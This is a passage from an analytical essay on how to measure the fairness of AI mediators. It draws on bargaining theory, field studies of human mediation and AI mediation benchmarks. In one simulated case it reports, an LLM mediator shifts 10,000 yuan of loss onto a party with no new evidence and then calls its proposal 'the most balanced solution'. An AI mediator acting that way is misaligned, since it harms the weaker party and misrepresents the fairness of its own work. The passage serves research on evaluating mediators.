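Experts may also disagree about the law itself. If three of them think the landlord owes $1,800 and two think the landlord may deduct $800 for repainting, the entitlement is either $1,800 or $1,000. The tester should report both figures rather than the average, $1,480, which none of the experts believes is correct. Averaging can be right for the expected judgment, though, because the tenant doesn't know which judge will hear the case. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) cites a study of 1,300 alimony and child-support cases in a Florida county that found little consistency among judges about which factors counted, although individual judges were highly predictable. If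 the panel's views resemble those of the local judges, its disagreement reflects part of the risk of going to court.

Decided cases can also supply a baseline. Split-Up, an earlier Australian program, used cases, textbooks and expert advice to predict how a court would divide a couple's property. A single judgment shows only one of the possible awards. Even 100 closely similar cases, 80 of them won by the tenant, would give the expected judgment only to within about $140. Cases that reach judgment are also unusual. Abrahams and colleagues quote the legal scholar Marc Galanter, who found that trials fell from 11% of civil cases in the US federal courts in 1962 to 1.8% in 2002. Disputes with an obvious answer probably settle early, so the win rate among the rest may not apply to them. Published judgments may also be in the mediator's training data, in which case it could repeat the court's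 answer.

### Equal parties as the standard

The balanced baseline is the average settlement when the tester makes the parties equal. It avoids the legal question and works even where no expert could name a correct result, as in a dispute between neighbours about noise, as long as the tester can score the terms.

But the tester has to define "equal." If both parties know that the tenant has an 80% chance of winning, the middle of the bargaining zone is $1,440. If both wrongly believe the chance is 50%, the tenant will accept anything above $600, the landlord will pay up to $1,200, and the middle is $900. The parties are equally informed in both cases, but their shared mistake costs the tenant $540, so the sensible standard is two well-informed parties. Court costs are less of a problem, because the middle stays at $1,440 whether both sides face $300 or both face $900. Two mild parties and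 two forceful ones may settle at the same average, but the forceful pair will probably reach impasse more often, so the tester should choose one level of assertiveness in advance and report it.

A more serious weakness is that the same mediator handles both sets of runs. Suppose it tends to side with landlords and brings equal parties to $1,250. If the parties settle at $1,250 again when the landlord is forceful, the difference is zero and the mediator passes the test, even though the tenant received $190 less than the expected judgment both times. The models that play the parties can cause the same error. In the car-sale experiment, for example, buyers did better than sellers even when neither side had an advantage.

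Using the expected judgment alongside the balanced baseline would reveal the missing $190, but not whether the mediator or the simulated parties were responsible. Runs without a mediator would help to answer that. In an invented dispute, the expected judgment also allows a more precise comparison, because it is a fixed number. If settlements typically vary by $150, the average of 100 mediations can be compared with an expected judgment of $1,440 to within about $29. The margin would be $42 for a comparison with 100 balanced runs, because their average is also uncertain.

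### Formulas from bargaining theory

Economists have a different way to define a fair settlement. They start with what each party would get without a deal and ask how the two should divide the gains from making one. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), proposed the settlement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. If the landlord pays x, the product in the deposit dispute is

(x − $1,140) × ($1,740 − x).

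At $1,150 the gains are $10 and $590, and their product is 5,900. At $1,440 each side gains $300 and the product reaches its maximum of 90,000. When both parties care only about money and are neutral about risk, as here, the Nash solution is the midpoint of the zone:

x = J + (landlord's costs − tenant's costs) / 2.

So it equals the expected judgment only when the two sides' costs are equal.

Nash derived the formula from four conditions, or axioms, that he thought a solution should satisfy:

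- Pareto optimality: no other available settlement would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions gain equally.
- Invariance: changing the units in which one party's satisfaction is measured does not change the settlement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing settlements that the solution would not have selected does not change the one it selects.

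Nash's last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is controversial. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced it with monotonicity. Roughly, if new options raise the most one party can get for any given amount the other receives, that party should not end up worse off. Under their solution, each party receives the same fraction of the most it could gain. In *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, Rachmilevitch notes that among solutions satisfying the axioms these two share, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity.

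In the original deposit dispute, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree. Each party can gain at most $600, and giving each half of that leads to a settlement of $1,440. The solutions differ if the landlord's agent has authority to pay no more than $1,500. The Nash solution is still $1,440, which is within the agent's limit. But the tenant can now gain at most $360, while the landlord can still gain $600. Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each party the same fraction of their maximum gain, 62.5%, which lowers the settlement to $1,365. The landlord may have set the limit to get this reduction, so a tester who used Kalai-Smorodinsky could be treating a bargaining tactic as grounds for a lower payment.

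The table shows how the baselines respond to several changes, assuming that both parties know about each one.

| Change to the dispute | Full entitlement | Expected judgment | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $1,440 | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Landlord becomes more forceful | $1,800 | $1,440 | $1,440 | $1,440 |
| Tenant's chance of proof falls to 50% | $1,800 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
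| Tenant's court costs rise to $900 | $1,800 | $1,440 | $1,140 | $1,140 |
| Landlord's agent can pay at most $1,500 | $1,800 | $1,440 | $1,440 | $1,365 |

Assertiveness changes none of the figures, so a test of its effect can largely avoid the argument over which baseline is right. A test of unequal alternatives has to address that argument, because the alternatives change the figures. When the tenant's costs rise to $900, the tenant's reservation value falls to $540 and the midpoint of the zone to $1,140. Under Nash's standard, both the earlier $1,440 and the new $1,140 are fair because in each case the two parties gain equally from settling, even though the tenant receives $300 less for the same claim.

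Bargaining theorists tend to see it as a strength when a solution pays a party more as its alternative improves. In *Monotonicity with Respect to the Disagreement Point and A New Solution*, Lahiri (1988) proposes a solution with this property and says the property agrees with intuition. It seems reasonable when two companies are dividing the profits of a joint venture, since neither owes the other anything until they agree. It seems less reasonable in the landlord's case, because the landlord already owes the tenant money.

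The lower figure also isn't needed to get a deal. Even when court would cost the tenant $900, the landlord is better off paying $1,440 than going to court and paying $1,740 on average. As long as both sides know the odds and are neutral about risk, the expected judgment always lies inside the bargaining zone. That makes it a better standard than the Nash solution for a dispute over an existing debt, although the Nash solution may still predict what the parties will do better.

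Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions because, when two people want an object that cannot be divided, both solutions rank tossing a coin for it above giving it to either person. Under the usual theory of rational choice, a coin toss is worth the average of its two outcomes, so it cannot be better than both. Peitler instead proposes scaling each party's gains so that its best possible result counts as 1, then choosing the settlement with the highest total.

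In the original deposit dispute, that total is 1 for every settlement in the zone, so Peitler's formula rates $1,150 and $1,730 equally. Adding the agent's $1,500 limit leaves Nash's answer at $1,440, lowers Kalai and Smorodinsky's to $1,365 and makes Peitler's $1,500, the highest payment available. A tester using a formula should choose it before seeing any results.

To use any of these formulas, the tester also needs a number for how much each party values each possible settlement. The tester has to know what the tenant would give up for the reference letter and how much certainty is worth to each side, but because of the invariance axiom, not whether $100 matters more to the tenant than to the landlord. With these values, a formula can include interests that a court would ignore. Once the letter is available, for example, the Nash solution is $1,330 plus the letter, because each side then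 gains $390. In a simulation, the tester can write the letter's $200 value into the tenant's briefing, but a real tenant has to report it and may exaggerate or not know.

Designers of negotiation software have had to decide whether fairness means satisfying both parties equally or following the law. Abrahams and colleagues built Family_Winner, a program that asked divorcing parents to rate what they wanted and tried to satisfy both to a similar degree. Victoria Legal Aid pointed out that this served the parents' interests, while Australian family law puts the children's interests first. Abrahams and colleagues also cite an argument that women tend to be more reluctant than men to prolong a conflict, so they may accept a settlement that satisfies them but is plainly unjust.

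A later version, AssetDivider, lets a mediator set the percentage split first and then allocates the property according to each person's ratings. In one example with a 60/40 split, the wife received the house, which she wanted most, and a car, together worth $160,000 after the mortgage. The husband received shares, savings, a boat and the other car, together worth $110,000. A fairness test can likewise use the law to decide how much each side should get and the parties' preferences to decide what form it should take.

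### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

People in real disputes bargain with some idea of what a court would do. Mnookin and Kornhauser called this bargaining in the shadow of the law. They argued that divorce law matters mainly to the large majority of couples who never have a contested hearing, because the likely court result gives each spouse "bargaining chips". In their example, a couple have shares worth $10,000, a court would award each spouse half, and going to court would cost each of them $1,000. Neither should accept less than $4,000, and they would probably settle at $5,000. As in the deposit dispute, equal costs put the midpoint of the acceptable range at the court's award.

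Legal rules are only one of the five influences on a settlement that Mnookin and Kornhauser identify. The others are the parties' preferences, the uncertainty of the court result and the parties' attitudes to risk, the costs of the dispute and each party's ability to bear them, and strategic behaviour such as bluffing. A party who can more easily bear the costs has an advantage, as does a party who enjoys risk when the other fears it.

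Their example also shows how a threat can work without changing the law or the costs. The husband says he will go to court unless his wife accepts $4,500. She should ignore him, since going to court would leave him with only $4,000. But if she believes he is spiteful enough to go anyway, she may give in. A settlement in the shadow of the law can therefore fall well short of what the law would provide, and a forceful manner may be enough to cause this.

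Researchers also disagree about how much influence the law has. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of recently divorced men and women, treats this as an open question. It hypothesizes that the law's effect depends on how people frame their claim, how their lawyers are involved and who they turn to for information. A tenant who sees the return of the deposit as a favour from the landlord, rather than a debt, may never use their legal advantage.

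### Whether mediators answer for outcomes

Holding a mediator to any of these baselines assumes that it is responsible for the terms of the settlement, which some mediators would deny. The *Vermont Law Review* published an exchange on this in 1981, about disputes over dams, power stations and land. In *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, Susskind (1981) argued that environmental mediators should attend to the results of the agreements they help to make. His four concerns were the effects on groups with little or no representation, gains that the parties had missed, long-term and spillover effects, and precedents. He wanted agreements to be "just and stable", and accepted that mediators who pursued this would have to intervene more forcefully and might appear less neutral.

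One of his cases was the Foothills water project near Denver, where a congressman, Wirth, brokered a settlement. The Denver Water Board got its dam. The environmental groups got promises about the river's flow, a citizens' advisory committee and payment of their legal fees. The city's water users, who might face future shortages as a result, had no chance to choose a representative.

Stulberg (1981), in *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, replied that a commitment to neutrality defines a mediator. He asked who had authorised the mediator to secure the best outcome, and doubted that anyone could calculate it. He added that parties might stop confiding in a mediator who preferred one result, and that such a mediator could arrange the agenda or meeting times to favour it. If mediation protects the public badly, he argued, people should use another procedure. McCrory (1981), in *Environmental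 Mediation*, published in the same issue, also used neutrality as a standard for judging Susskind's proposal.

Parts of this exchange do not apply to a deposit dispute. Susskind worried mostly about people who were absent, and both the tenant and the landlord are present. Stulberg's doubts about calculation are also weaker when the expected judgment can be worked out in one line of arithmetic. But the concern about precedent may still apply. Susskind observed that informal settlements can come to bind other people in similar situations, and an AI mediator that settled thousands of deposit disputes at $1,150 might make that the going rate.

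Stulberg wrote that one of a neutral mediator's jobs is to tell a party when the other side will not concede, without judging whether it should. If a forceful landlord refuses to go above $1,260, a neutral mediator will report this and the tenant may accept. The tenant has lost $180 compared with the balanced baseline, although the mediator has done what Stulberg asks. On his view, a better baseline is what the same two people reach alone, with a swap test to check that the mediator reports a stubborn tenant's refusals just as faithfully. If Susskind's view applies to private disputes as well, the mediator is responsible for the $180 loss even if it treated both sides alike.

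Even Stulberg does not leave the terms entirely to the parties. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, he would have the mediator press them on whether it was lawful, would survive review and served their own interests. The mediator could then withdraw as a matter of personal conscience. A tenant about to sign for $600, unaware that going to court is worth $1,140, is acting against their own interests, so a mediator could ask about it under Stulberg's rules. Both camps could therefore use the reservation value as a minimum standard.

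In a later essay for Boston Review, Susskind still listed how to represent absent interests as an unsettled question. He also noted a tension between mediation, which fits each solution to the people involved, and the legal principle of treating similar situations alike. That tension mostly disappears in a test where only the landlord's manner changes, because few people would defend basing a deposit settlement on how loudly the landlord argues.

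Stulberg's position is easiest to defend when somebody else reviews the agreement. Mnookin and Kornhauser found little such review in divorce cases, where courts mostly approved whatever the couple had agreed. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce lasted four minutes. A private settlement over a deposit may get no review at all, so the mediator may be the only neutral party to see its terms before the tenant signs.

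## What field studies of human mediation found about who gains

Researchers who study real disputes cannot choose how strong each side's case is, as a tester who invents a dispute can. Some have instead compared mediated settlements with court awards in similar cases. Others have checked whether tenants with valid legal claims received anything for those claims. Their work shows how weaker parties lose money in practice, and how easily a comparison between unequal parties can mislead.

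### Small claims in Albuquerque

The MetroCourt study followed civil cases in 1990 and 1991 in an Albuquerque court that heard claims of up to $5,000. LaFree and Rack (1996), in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes*, found no earlier published study that systematically compared what minority disputants got in court and in mediation. The researchers picked cases for mediation at random from newly answered claims. Volunteer mediators worked in pairs, typically for about 70 minutes, and were trained not to predict what a court would do.

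Cases were not randomly assigned to mediation or court, though. Parties could refuse mediation, and claimants with lawyers refused more often. The court sample consisted of 323 cases that had reached a judgment, and in 78 of them the parties had already tried mediation and failed to agree.

LaFree and Rack measured each outcome by dividing the amount the claimant received by the amount claimed. A tenant who claims $1,800 and settles for $1,260 scores 0.70. The ratio doesn't account for the merits of the claim, so a tenant who claims $2,500 for the same deposit and also gets $1,260 scores only 0.50. A tester who used it to study assertiveness could mistake a high opening claim for a bad result.

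These were the average ratios for claimants. "Anglo" is the usual term in the American Southwest for non-Hispanic white people. Among the minority claimants, 88% were Hispanic.

| Claimants | In court | In mediation |
|---|---|---|
| Anglo men | 0.735 | 0.712 |
| Anglo women | 0.601 | 0.689 |
| Minority men | 0.553 | 0.398 |
| Minority women | 0.653 | 0.458 |

Much of the gap came from the kinds of cases people brought. Businesses collecting debts tend to recover a large share of what they claim, and minority claimants in mediation were less likely than Anglo men to be collecting business debts. LaFree and Rack used regression to control for the size of the claim, the type of case, the presence of lawyers and several other features. With these controls, the shortfall of minority men relative to Anglo men in court fell from 0.197 to 0.080 and was no longer statistically significant. In mediation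 it fell from 0.381 to 0.197, or about $355 on an $1,800 claim, and remained significant. The remaining shortfall for minority women in mediation was 0.148, which just missed significance.

LaFree and Rack see limited support for the idea that ethnicity matters more in mediation than in court. The support may be weaker than that, because the two remaining shortfalls for minority men differ by 0.117, with a standard error of about 0.105, so chance could easily have produced the difference. None of the controls measures the strength of the claimant's evidence. Weaker evidence and bias might each explain some of the $355.

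The project's earlier report, *MetroCourt Project Final Report* (Hermann, LaFree and colleagues, 1993), found that minority claimants consistently received less and minority respondents consistently paid more, with larger gaps in mediation. But in the 1996 analysis, minority respondents did not pay significantly more in either setting after controls were added.

The earlier report also used a measure devised by the researcher Neil Vidmar, which subtracts whatever the respondent admits owing from both the claim and the settlement. If the landlord admits to $900 of the $1,800 and the parties settle at $1,260, the tenant has received 70% of the claim but only 40% of the money in dispute. When LaFree and Rack used this measure, the shortfall for minority women in mediation became significant. They traced the change to two cases brought by professional collection agents, which shows how much a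 few cases can affect the results for a small group.

### The mediators' part in the gap

The gap between Anglo and minority claimants depended on the mediators' ethnicity. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants averaged 0.715 and minority claimants 0.374. The gap was similar with mixed pairs, at 0.759 and 0.406. With two minority mediators, the averages were 0.607 and 0.495, and the difference was not significant.

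About half of that narrowing came from Anglo claimants receiving less. A tester who measured only the gap would miss this, and could rate an AI mediator as fair when it treats claimants equally by giving them all less. The average of 0.495 for minority claimants with two minority mediators is also uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, because there were only 16 of them.

LaFree and Rack suggest three causes for the low payments, and each calls for a different check in a test of an AI mediator. One is that respondents admitted less liability to minority claimants and conceded less to them during the session. Runs without a mediator would show how much of this happens anyway.

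The mediators may also have treated the claims differently. In one case, a Hispanic man had witnesses to vandalism by his Anglo neighbours, who had already confessed to most of the damage. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and turned to helping the neighbours work out what they wanted. In another case, a mediator called a minority claimant "less willing" to negotiate because he took longer to drop his claim. She called the respondent "more willing", although he had refused to concede anything on the claim and offered only substitutes for money, which the claimant found unacceptable. In both cases, the mediators judged the parties by their manner and judged the one with the claim more harshly. A tester can check an AI mediator for the same pattern by asking it to describe each party, then swapping the parties' statements and comparing the new descriptions with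 the old ones.

Finally, minority claimants may have wanted different things. They settled for something other than money about twice as often as Anglo claimants (26.1% against 12.5%). Rack argues in her own book that Latinos and Anglos really do differ culturally in how they pursue monetary justice, and that not everyone tries to maximise their own outcome at the other side's expense. If she is right, lower payments partly reflect what claimants chose. But LaFree and Rack left out settlements with a substantial non-monetary part because they could not reliably put a dollar value on them, so we cannot tell from the ratios whether those claimants made a good trade.

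### Where the weaker side did no worse

Other results from small claims courts are more favourable to mediation. LaFree and Rack report that Vidmar, after allowing for admitted liability, found consumers and tenants just as likely to achieve justice as their more powerful opponents, both in mediation and in court. The small-claims sessions in research of that period lasted 10 to 30 minutes, and the third party told people what a court would probably decide. These predictions may have helped the weaker side by correcting its view of the odds, although Vidmar's comparison doesn't isolate their effect. Minority claimants had worse results with the Albuquerque volunteers, who were told not to predict the judgment. This contrast is a reason to test an AI mediator both with and without permission to make such predictions.

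Experience and legal help also made less difference in mediation than many critics had feared. In the Albuquerque courtroom, claimants with a lawyer recovered 28.0 percentage points more of their claim than those without one, other things equal, or $504 on an $1,800 claim. In mediation the advantage was 4.1 points, or $74. The difference between the two settings is hard to explain by chance.

Selection could still account for some of this result. Claimants with lawyers were more likely to refuse mediation, and some of those who accepted had a reason to take less. One lawyer told the researchers that she let people say how much they could afford because "you get more that way". She was giving up part of the claim for a better chance of being paid, which is not really a loss of bargaining power.

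Anglo women who mediated reached agreement in 75% of cases, compared with 60% overall. As respondents, they paid somewhat less than Anglo men even after the controls, though that result was only marginally significant. LaFree and Rack take these results as evidence that mediation is not generally unfair to women, at least in small claims, but they warn that divorce and custody cases might be different.

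The differences between court and mediation are probably not all due to the kinds of cases each handles. Wissler (1995), in *Mediation and Adjudication in the Small Claims Court*, compared case characteristics in four Boston-area courts and concluded that the differences came from the processes. Earlier studies that Wissler cites had found that mediation led to more intermediate outcomes and better compliance. In a deposit dispute where the court would award $1,800 or nothing, settlements of $1,440 and $1,150 are both intermediate, so more intermediate outcomes are little evidence of which side gained.

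### Eviction settlements written by one side

The most lopsided settlements in this literature come from disputes that mostly had no mediator. Summers (2026), in *Settlements of Adhesion*, collected all 1,577 settled non-payment eviction cases filed in the Boston Housing Court in 2019 in which the landlord had a lawyer. Tenants had a lawyer in fewer than 5% of them. Summers also spent 23 hours watching settlement talks in the courthouse hallways and interviewed tenants and landlords' lawyers.

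Twelve law firms handled three-quarters of the cases. Each brought its own typed agreement, which tenants signed. Summers examined 1,008 of these firms' settlements with unrepresented tenants, all of which let the tenant stay in the flat on certain conditions. She checked them for five terms, such as a waiver of all the tenant's claims against the landlord. The terms matched the same firm's other settlements 99.9% of the time but differed between firms, so a tenant's terms depended on which firm the landlord had hired. For example, three firms always made tenants give up the right to ask a judge to postpone an eviction, a fourth nearly always did, and the other eight almost never did.

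Massachusetts law lets tenants reduce the rent they owe if, for example, the landlord has left the home in bad repair. Only one of the 1,008 settlements included such a reduction. Summers saw the two sides negotiate only the repayment schedule.

The court files rarely show the merits, so Summers cannot say how many of these tenants had a valid claim. She infers from research on housing conditions, and from her decade as an eviction defence lawyer, that many did. Her earlier study of New York City, *The Limits of Good Law* (Summers, 2020), has better evidence on this point. She coded more than 1,200 eviction files and matched cases to the city's records of housing code violations, which gave her a check on the merits that was independent of the negotiation. Fewer than 2% of tenants with a valid claim about the condition of their home received a rent reduction. The figure was 7% where the city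 had cited the landlord for hazardous conditions.

Having a lawyer improved a tenant's chances of a rent reduction, but at least 70% of represented tenants with valid claims still got none. One represented tenant in the Bronx had a collapsed bathroom ceiling, mould and mice. After more than a year in court, she agreed to repay all the back rent, and the landlord had still not made the repairs. Making a party better informed may therefore do little to improve the terms if the other side treats them as fixed.

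These studies did not test mediators. Most of the Boston talks Summers describes were directly between a tenant and a landlord's lawyer. Court staff mediated some cases in private, and her data include those settlements, but she could not observe the sessions. When no mediator had taken part, a clerk or mediator went over the finished agreement with the tenant. But no more than 3.4% of the forms had a handwritten change or addition in the tenant's favour. A neutral person who arrives after one side has written the terms may have little influence over them.

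In the deposit test, the tester can therefore have the landlord open with a complete written agreement and then score every term in it as well as the sum, because a mediator might get the tenant $1,440 but leave in a clause that waives any other claim.

The tester can also change the merits while holding the parties' strength constant. If the tenant's chance of proving the claim falls from 80% to 50%, the expected judgment drops from $1,440 to $900. A mediator that settled both versions at $1,170 would be inside the bargaining zone each time, and might not respond to a forceful landlord. A test that varied only assertiveness would then miss that, measured against the expected judgment, the tenant gets $270 too little with the strong case and $270 too much with the weak one.

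### Satisfied parties and unpaid settlements

In the Albuquerque study, a Hispanic woman who owned a jewellery business sued an Anglo businessman for the cost of a silver belt buckle he had damaged. They reached a non-monetary settlement. She told the researchers that she was not happy with it and was "not comfortable with confronting him", yet rated herself very satisfied with the outcome. She may have valued an end to the conflict more than the money, or accepted less because the confrontation was unpleasant, and her rating doesn't show which.

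Much of what researchers know about small claims mediation comes from ratings and recollections. *The Effectiveness of Court Connected Dispute Resolution in Civil Cases* reviews ten studies, five of which relied mainly on interviews with participants.

Settlement terms can also be misleading if they aren't carried out. Summers looked at New York cases in which a landlord had agreed to repairs in one settlement and the parties later signed another. In 72% of them, the tenant reported at a later hearing that the repairs were still outstanding. In the deposit dispute, a promise of $1,440 with an 80% chance of payment is worth $1,152 on average, while a promise of $1,300 with a 95% chance is worth $1,235. So a mediator that persuaded the tenant to take the smaller sum could be protecting the tenant.

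### What simulation removes

The largest problem with the Albuquerque data was that different people brought different cases. A simulation avoids this problem because the tester sets the merits of each case, including the strength of the evidence, which LaFree and Rack could not measure. The swap test then replaces their statistical controls.

Stronger parties in a simulation cannot remove themselves from the sample by refusing to mediate. LaFree and Rack had to exclude 94 mediations that ended without agreement and 32 with substantial non-monetary terms, together 45% of the mediated cases they had collected. A simulation records the last offers and the full conversation in all such cases, although the tester still has to decide how to score an impasse.

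Small groups are also not an obstacle when testing AI mediators. In Albuquerque, six minority women whose claims were mediated by two women recovered an average of 6% of what they asked for, compared with 67% for the other claimants with two female mediators. Six cases are too few to tell whether the difference was due to the mediators, the disputes or bad luck. A tester can run the equivalent condition with an AI mediator several hundred times.

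Simulation is much less useful for learning what the parties want. A language model playing the jewellery owner will produce a statement of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, but that statement depends on the model's prompt and training, and there is no real loss behind it. The tester also decides in advance what a repair or an apology is worth, which the real settlements left open. A simulated landlord may not concede less to a Hispanic tenant, as some respondents in Albuquerque did, so an AI mediator could pass in simulation without having faced that resistance.

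## What existing tests of AI mediators measure

Tests of AI mediators mostly report whether the parties agreed, how satisfied they were and how quickly the mediator stepped in. They seldom report who got what, even though the testers have the facts and a transcript of every session. LaFree and Rack, by contrast, could report what share of a claim people recovered in Albuquerque, but knew little about the merits of the claims.

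### Early tests on fixed disputes

*Robots in the Middle* (Tan et al., 2024) gave language models a curated set of disputes and compared their choices with people's. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports that the models were better both at picking a suitable way to intervene and at writing the message. In another early study, Hale and others showed recorded disputes to a model and asked what it would have said as the mediator. Outside raters preferred its messages to those of novice human mediators.

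Tests that add an AI mediator's message to a recorded dispute can show that the message is sensible. But the people in the dispute never respond to it, so there is no settlement to score. Later tests run the whole mediation, usually with language models as the disputants.

### Success rates and satisfaction

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, built a simulation called AgentMediation from 330 real civil disputes in a database released by China's Supreme People's Court. In each dispute, two to six parties state their claims, and the mediator, which receives the established facts, drafts a first proposal. After up to five rounds of bargaining, the mediator makes a final proposal. The model DeepSeek-V3 plays every role by default.

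A mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final proposal. Each party also rates its own satisfaction, and a judge model rates the transcript for how far the parties agree (consensus) and how likely the dispute is to reach court (litigation risk). All three ratings run from 0 to 100. The table shows the results when Chen and colleagues gave a conflict mode to only one party, chosen at random.

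| Mode of one party | Success | Satisfaction | Consensus | Litigation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 54.77 | 70.96 | 24.00 |
| Accommodating | 88% | 54.21 | 71.50 | 21.00 |
| Collaborating | 93% | 57.71 | 73.25 | 21.25 |
| Compromising | 95% | 55.72 | 72.50 | 22.50 |
| Avoiding | 54% | 49.63 | 64.75 | 26.50 |
| Competing | 29% | 43.20 | 53.25 | 40.50 |

When one party is accommodating, meaning it puts the other's interests first, success rises from 82% to 88%, litigation risk falls from 24 to 21, and satisfaction barely changes. Disputes go slightly better on these measures, but the table doesn't include the terms, so it can't show what the accommodating party gave up.

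The satisfaction score is an average over all the parties, so it can hide a loss to one of them. If an accommodating tenant's satisfaction fell by 10 points and the landlord's rose by 9, the average would fall by half a point, which is about what the table shows. When Chen and colleagues made every party accommodating, success reached 97% while satisfaction fell to 53.35. They call this surface-level consensus, meaning that people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. If only one party is accommodating, all the dissatisfaction could be on one side.

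The improvement with one accommodating party is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues tested each mode for statistical significance only against the compromising mode, so they do not report whether the rise from 82% to 88% could be due to chance. When they repeated the experiment with another model, GLM-4-Plus, success rose from 71% to 79%, but litigation risk fell only from 27.00 to 26.75.

In AgentMediation, the mediation success rate falls to 29% when a party competes. That party might still do very well in the mediations that succeed, and might also do well in those that fail if the other side can't afford to go to court. AgentMediation doesn't assign a value to failed mediations, so the 29% rate doesn't show whether competing benefits the party.

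Two pairs of rows come closer to isolating assertiveness, because cooperativeness is the same within each pair. Among cooperative parties, the assertive (collaborating) ones succeed slightly more often than the unassertive (accommodating) ones, 93% against 88%. Among uncooperative parties, the assertive (competing) ones succeed far less often than the unassertive (avoiding) ones, 29% against 54%. So assertiveness seems to prevent agreement mainly when a party also ignores what the other side wants. These data don't show whether assertiveness wins a party more money.

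One simulated mediation, which Chen and colleagues print in full, shows that the terms can change a lot without affecting the metrics. A villager named Jian was minding Zhang's sheep when they ate treated corn that Jiang had left outside his shed. Thirty-four sheep died, a loss of about 50,000 yuan. The mediator assessed everyone's fault and finances and proposed that Jian pay 50% of the loss, Jiang pay 30% and Zhang bear the remaining 20%.

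Jiang said repeatedly that he could not afford his share, and raised his offer in small steps from 1,000 yuan. The mediator's first revision still had him paying 25%, or 12,500 yuan, but each later suggestion was only a little above his latest offer. In the final proposal, Jian paid 47% and Jiang 13%, leaving Zhang with 40%. Zhang's share of the loss had doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, although no new evidence about fault had come up. The mediator's figures were also inconsistent at one point, when it proposed that Zhang cover 15% of the loss alongside payments that would have left him with 45%.

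The mediator calls its final proposal the most balanced solution reached. Jiang may have been too poor to pay 15,000 yuan. If so, the first proposal was unrealistic, even though it claimed to allow for his finances. But AgentMediation would count either proposal as a success if all three men accepted it, and none of its measures records the 10,000 yuan shift.

AgentMediation measures how many of the applicable legal provisions a mediator cites, using a list that legal experts compiled for each dispute. DeepSeek-V3 cited 30% of them, or 36% with a legal search tool. This score measures legal knowledge but not fairness, because a mediator can cite the right section of tenancy law and still propose an unfair payment to the tenant, such as $1,150.

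### Measuring how close the parties get

Some tests track how close the parties are throughout the conversation instead of measuring success, which is all or nothing. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used six training exercises from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, each with several parties and topics. The model Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, each with its own ranking of the options on every topic.

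After each turn, another model, GPT-4.1, scores how much each pair of parties agrees, based on their goals, their understanding of the problem, whether they accept the proposed terms, their tone and how they make decisions. The main metric, consensus change, is the average score over the last ten turns minus the average over the first ten. Only one of the five elements concerns the terms, so a landlord could raise the score by becoming friendlier without offering more money.

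In ProMediate, consensus among competing parties rose by 6.8 points without a mediator, 7.0 with a simple AI mediator and 10.7 with a more elaborate one that looked for emotional and communication problems before choosing how to respond. Among avoiding parties, consensus rose by 17.5 points without a mediator, 14.3 with the simple one and 13.3 with the elaborate one, so both mediators did worse than none. Each figure is an average over 30 conversations. Everyone in a conversation had the same conflict mode, so ProMediate never tests a competing party against an avoiding one.

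*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), introduced in June, covers a wider range of disputes. One model searches the web for real conflicts in eight fields, from healthcare to international relations, and another rewrites them as fictional scenarios. Each party has a private brief that includes its fallback if talks fail and its priorities, shown as 100 points divided among the topics. The mediator sees the shared background, the list of topics and the conversation, but has to infer the parties' priorities.

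For each topic, a model judge rates agreement from 1 to 5. Yun and colleagues rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and average them across topics to get a consensus score, S. They run each scenario with and without a mediator and calculate

consensus gain = (S with mediator − S without) / (1 − S without) × 100.

If the parties reach 0.40 alone and 0.60 with a mediator, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap, and the gain is 33. A negative gain means the parties ended further apart than they did without help.

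Yun and colleagues tested eight mediators in 600 runs each. The best, GPT-5.4-mini, averaged 34.4, meaning it closed only about a third of the gap. The worst, Qwen3-30B, averaged 15.7. The two leading systems, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, are the small versions of their makers' models, so larger ones might do better. The averages cover 15 conditions, most of them deliberately difficult. In the ordinary version of the scenarios, Qwen3-235B typically closed about 56% of the gap.

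Gains fell by between 19 and 64 points, depending on the mediator, when the parties were competing. They fell by nearly as much when the parties were accommodating, which is surprising because accommodating parties settled more often in AgentMediation. The formula may partly explain this. Accommodating parties probably get close to agreement on their own, and the smaller the remaining gap, the more any drop lowers the gain. For example, a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 gives a gain of −50.

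The formula's score does not depend on which party concedes. In one scenario, based on the closure of a New York hospital, a hospital network bargains with a health regulator. On one issue, the options range from the network paying $70 million to expand a nearby emergency department to the network paying nothing. The mediator earns the same score whether the network agrees to pay the $70 million or the regulator agrees that the network will pay nothing.

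Yun and colleagues may also have filtered out some of the disputes that matter most for fairness. To make sure that a mediator had something to do, they kept only scenarios that ended in impasse in all three runs without a mediator. This filter would exclude disputes in which the weaker party gives in quickly, such as a deposit dispute in which the tenant signs for $600 on the third message. A mediator could do the most good in cases of this kind.

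SoCRATES includes some unequal pairs. In one condition, one party is composed while the other is emotionally volatile. Yun and colleagues checked that this difference was real by generating pairs of conversations with the same party set to two levels of reactivity. When DeepSeek-V3.2 played the party, human readers identified the more reactive version 87.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This is a good manipulation check, but it covers only emotional reactivity. For the competing, avoiding and accommodating modes, Yun and colleagues relied on earlier studies instead. They put each mode in the shared background, so both parties had the same one. They also acknowledge that consensus is only part of mediation quality and leave procedural fairness to future work.

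### Measuring changes in each party

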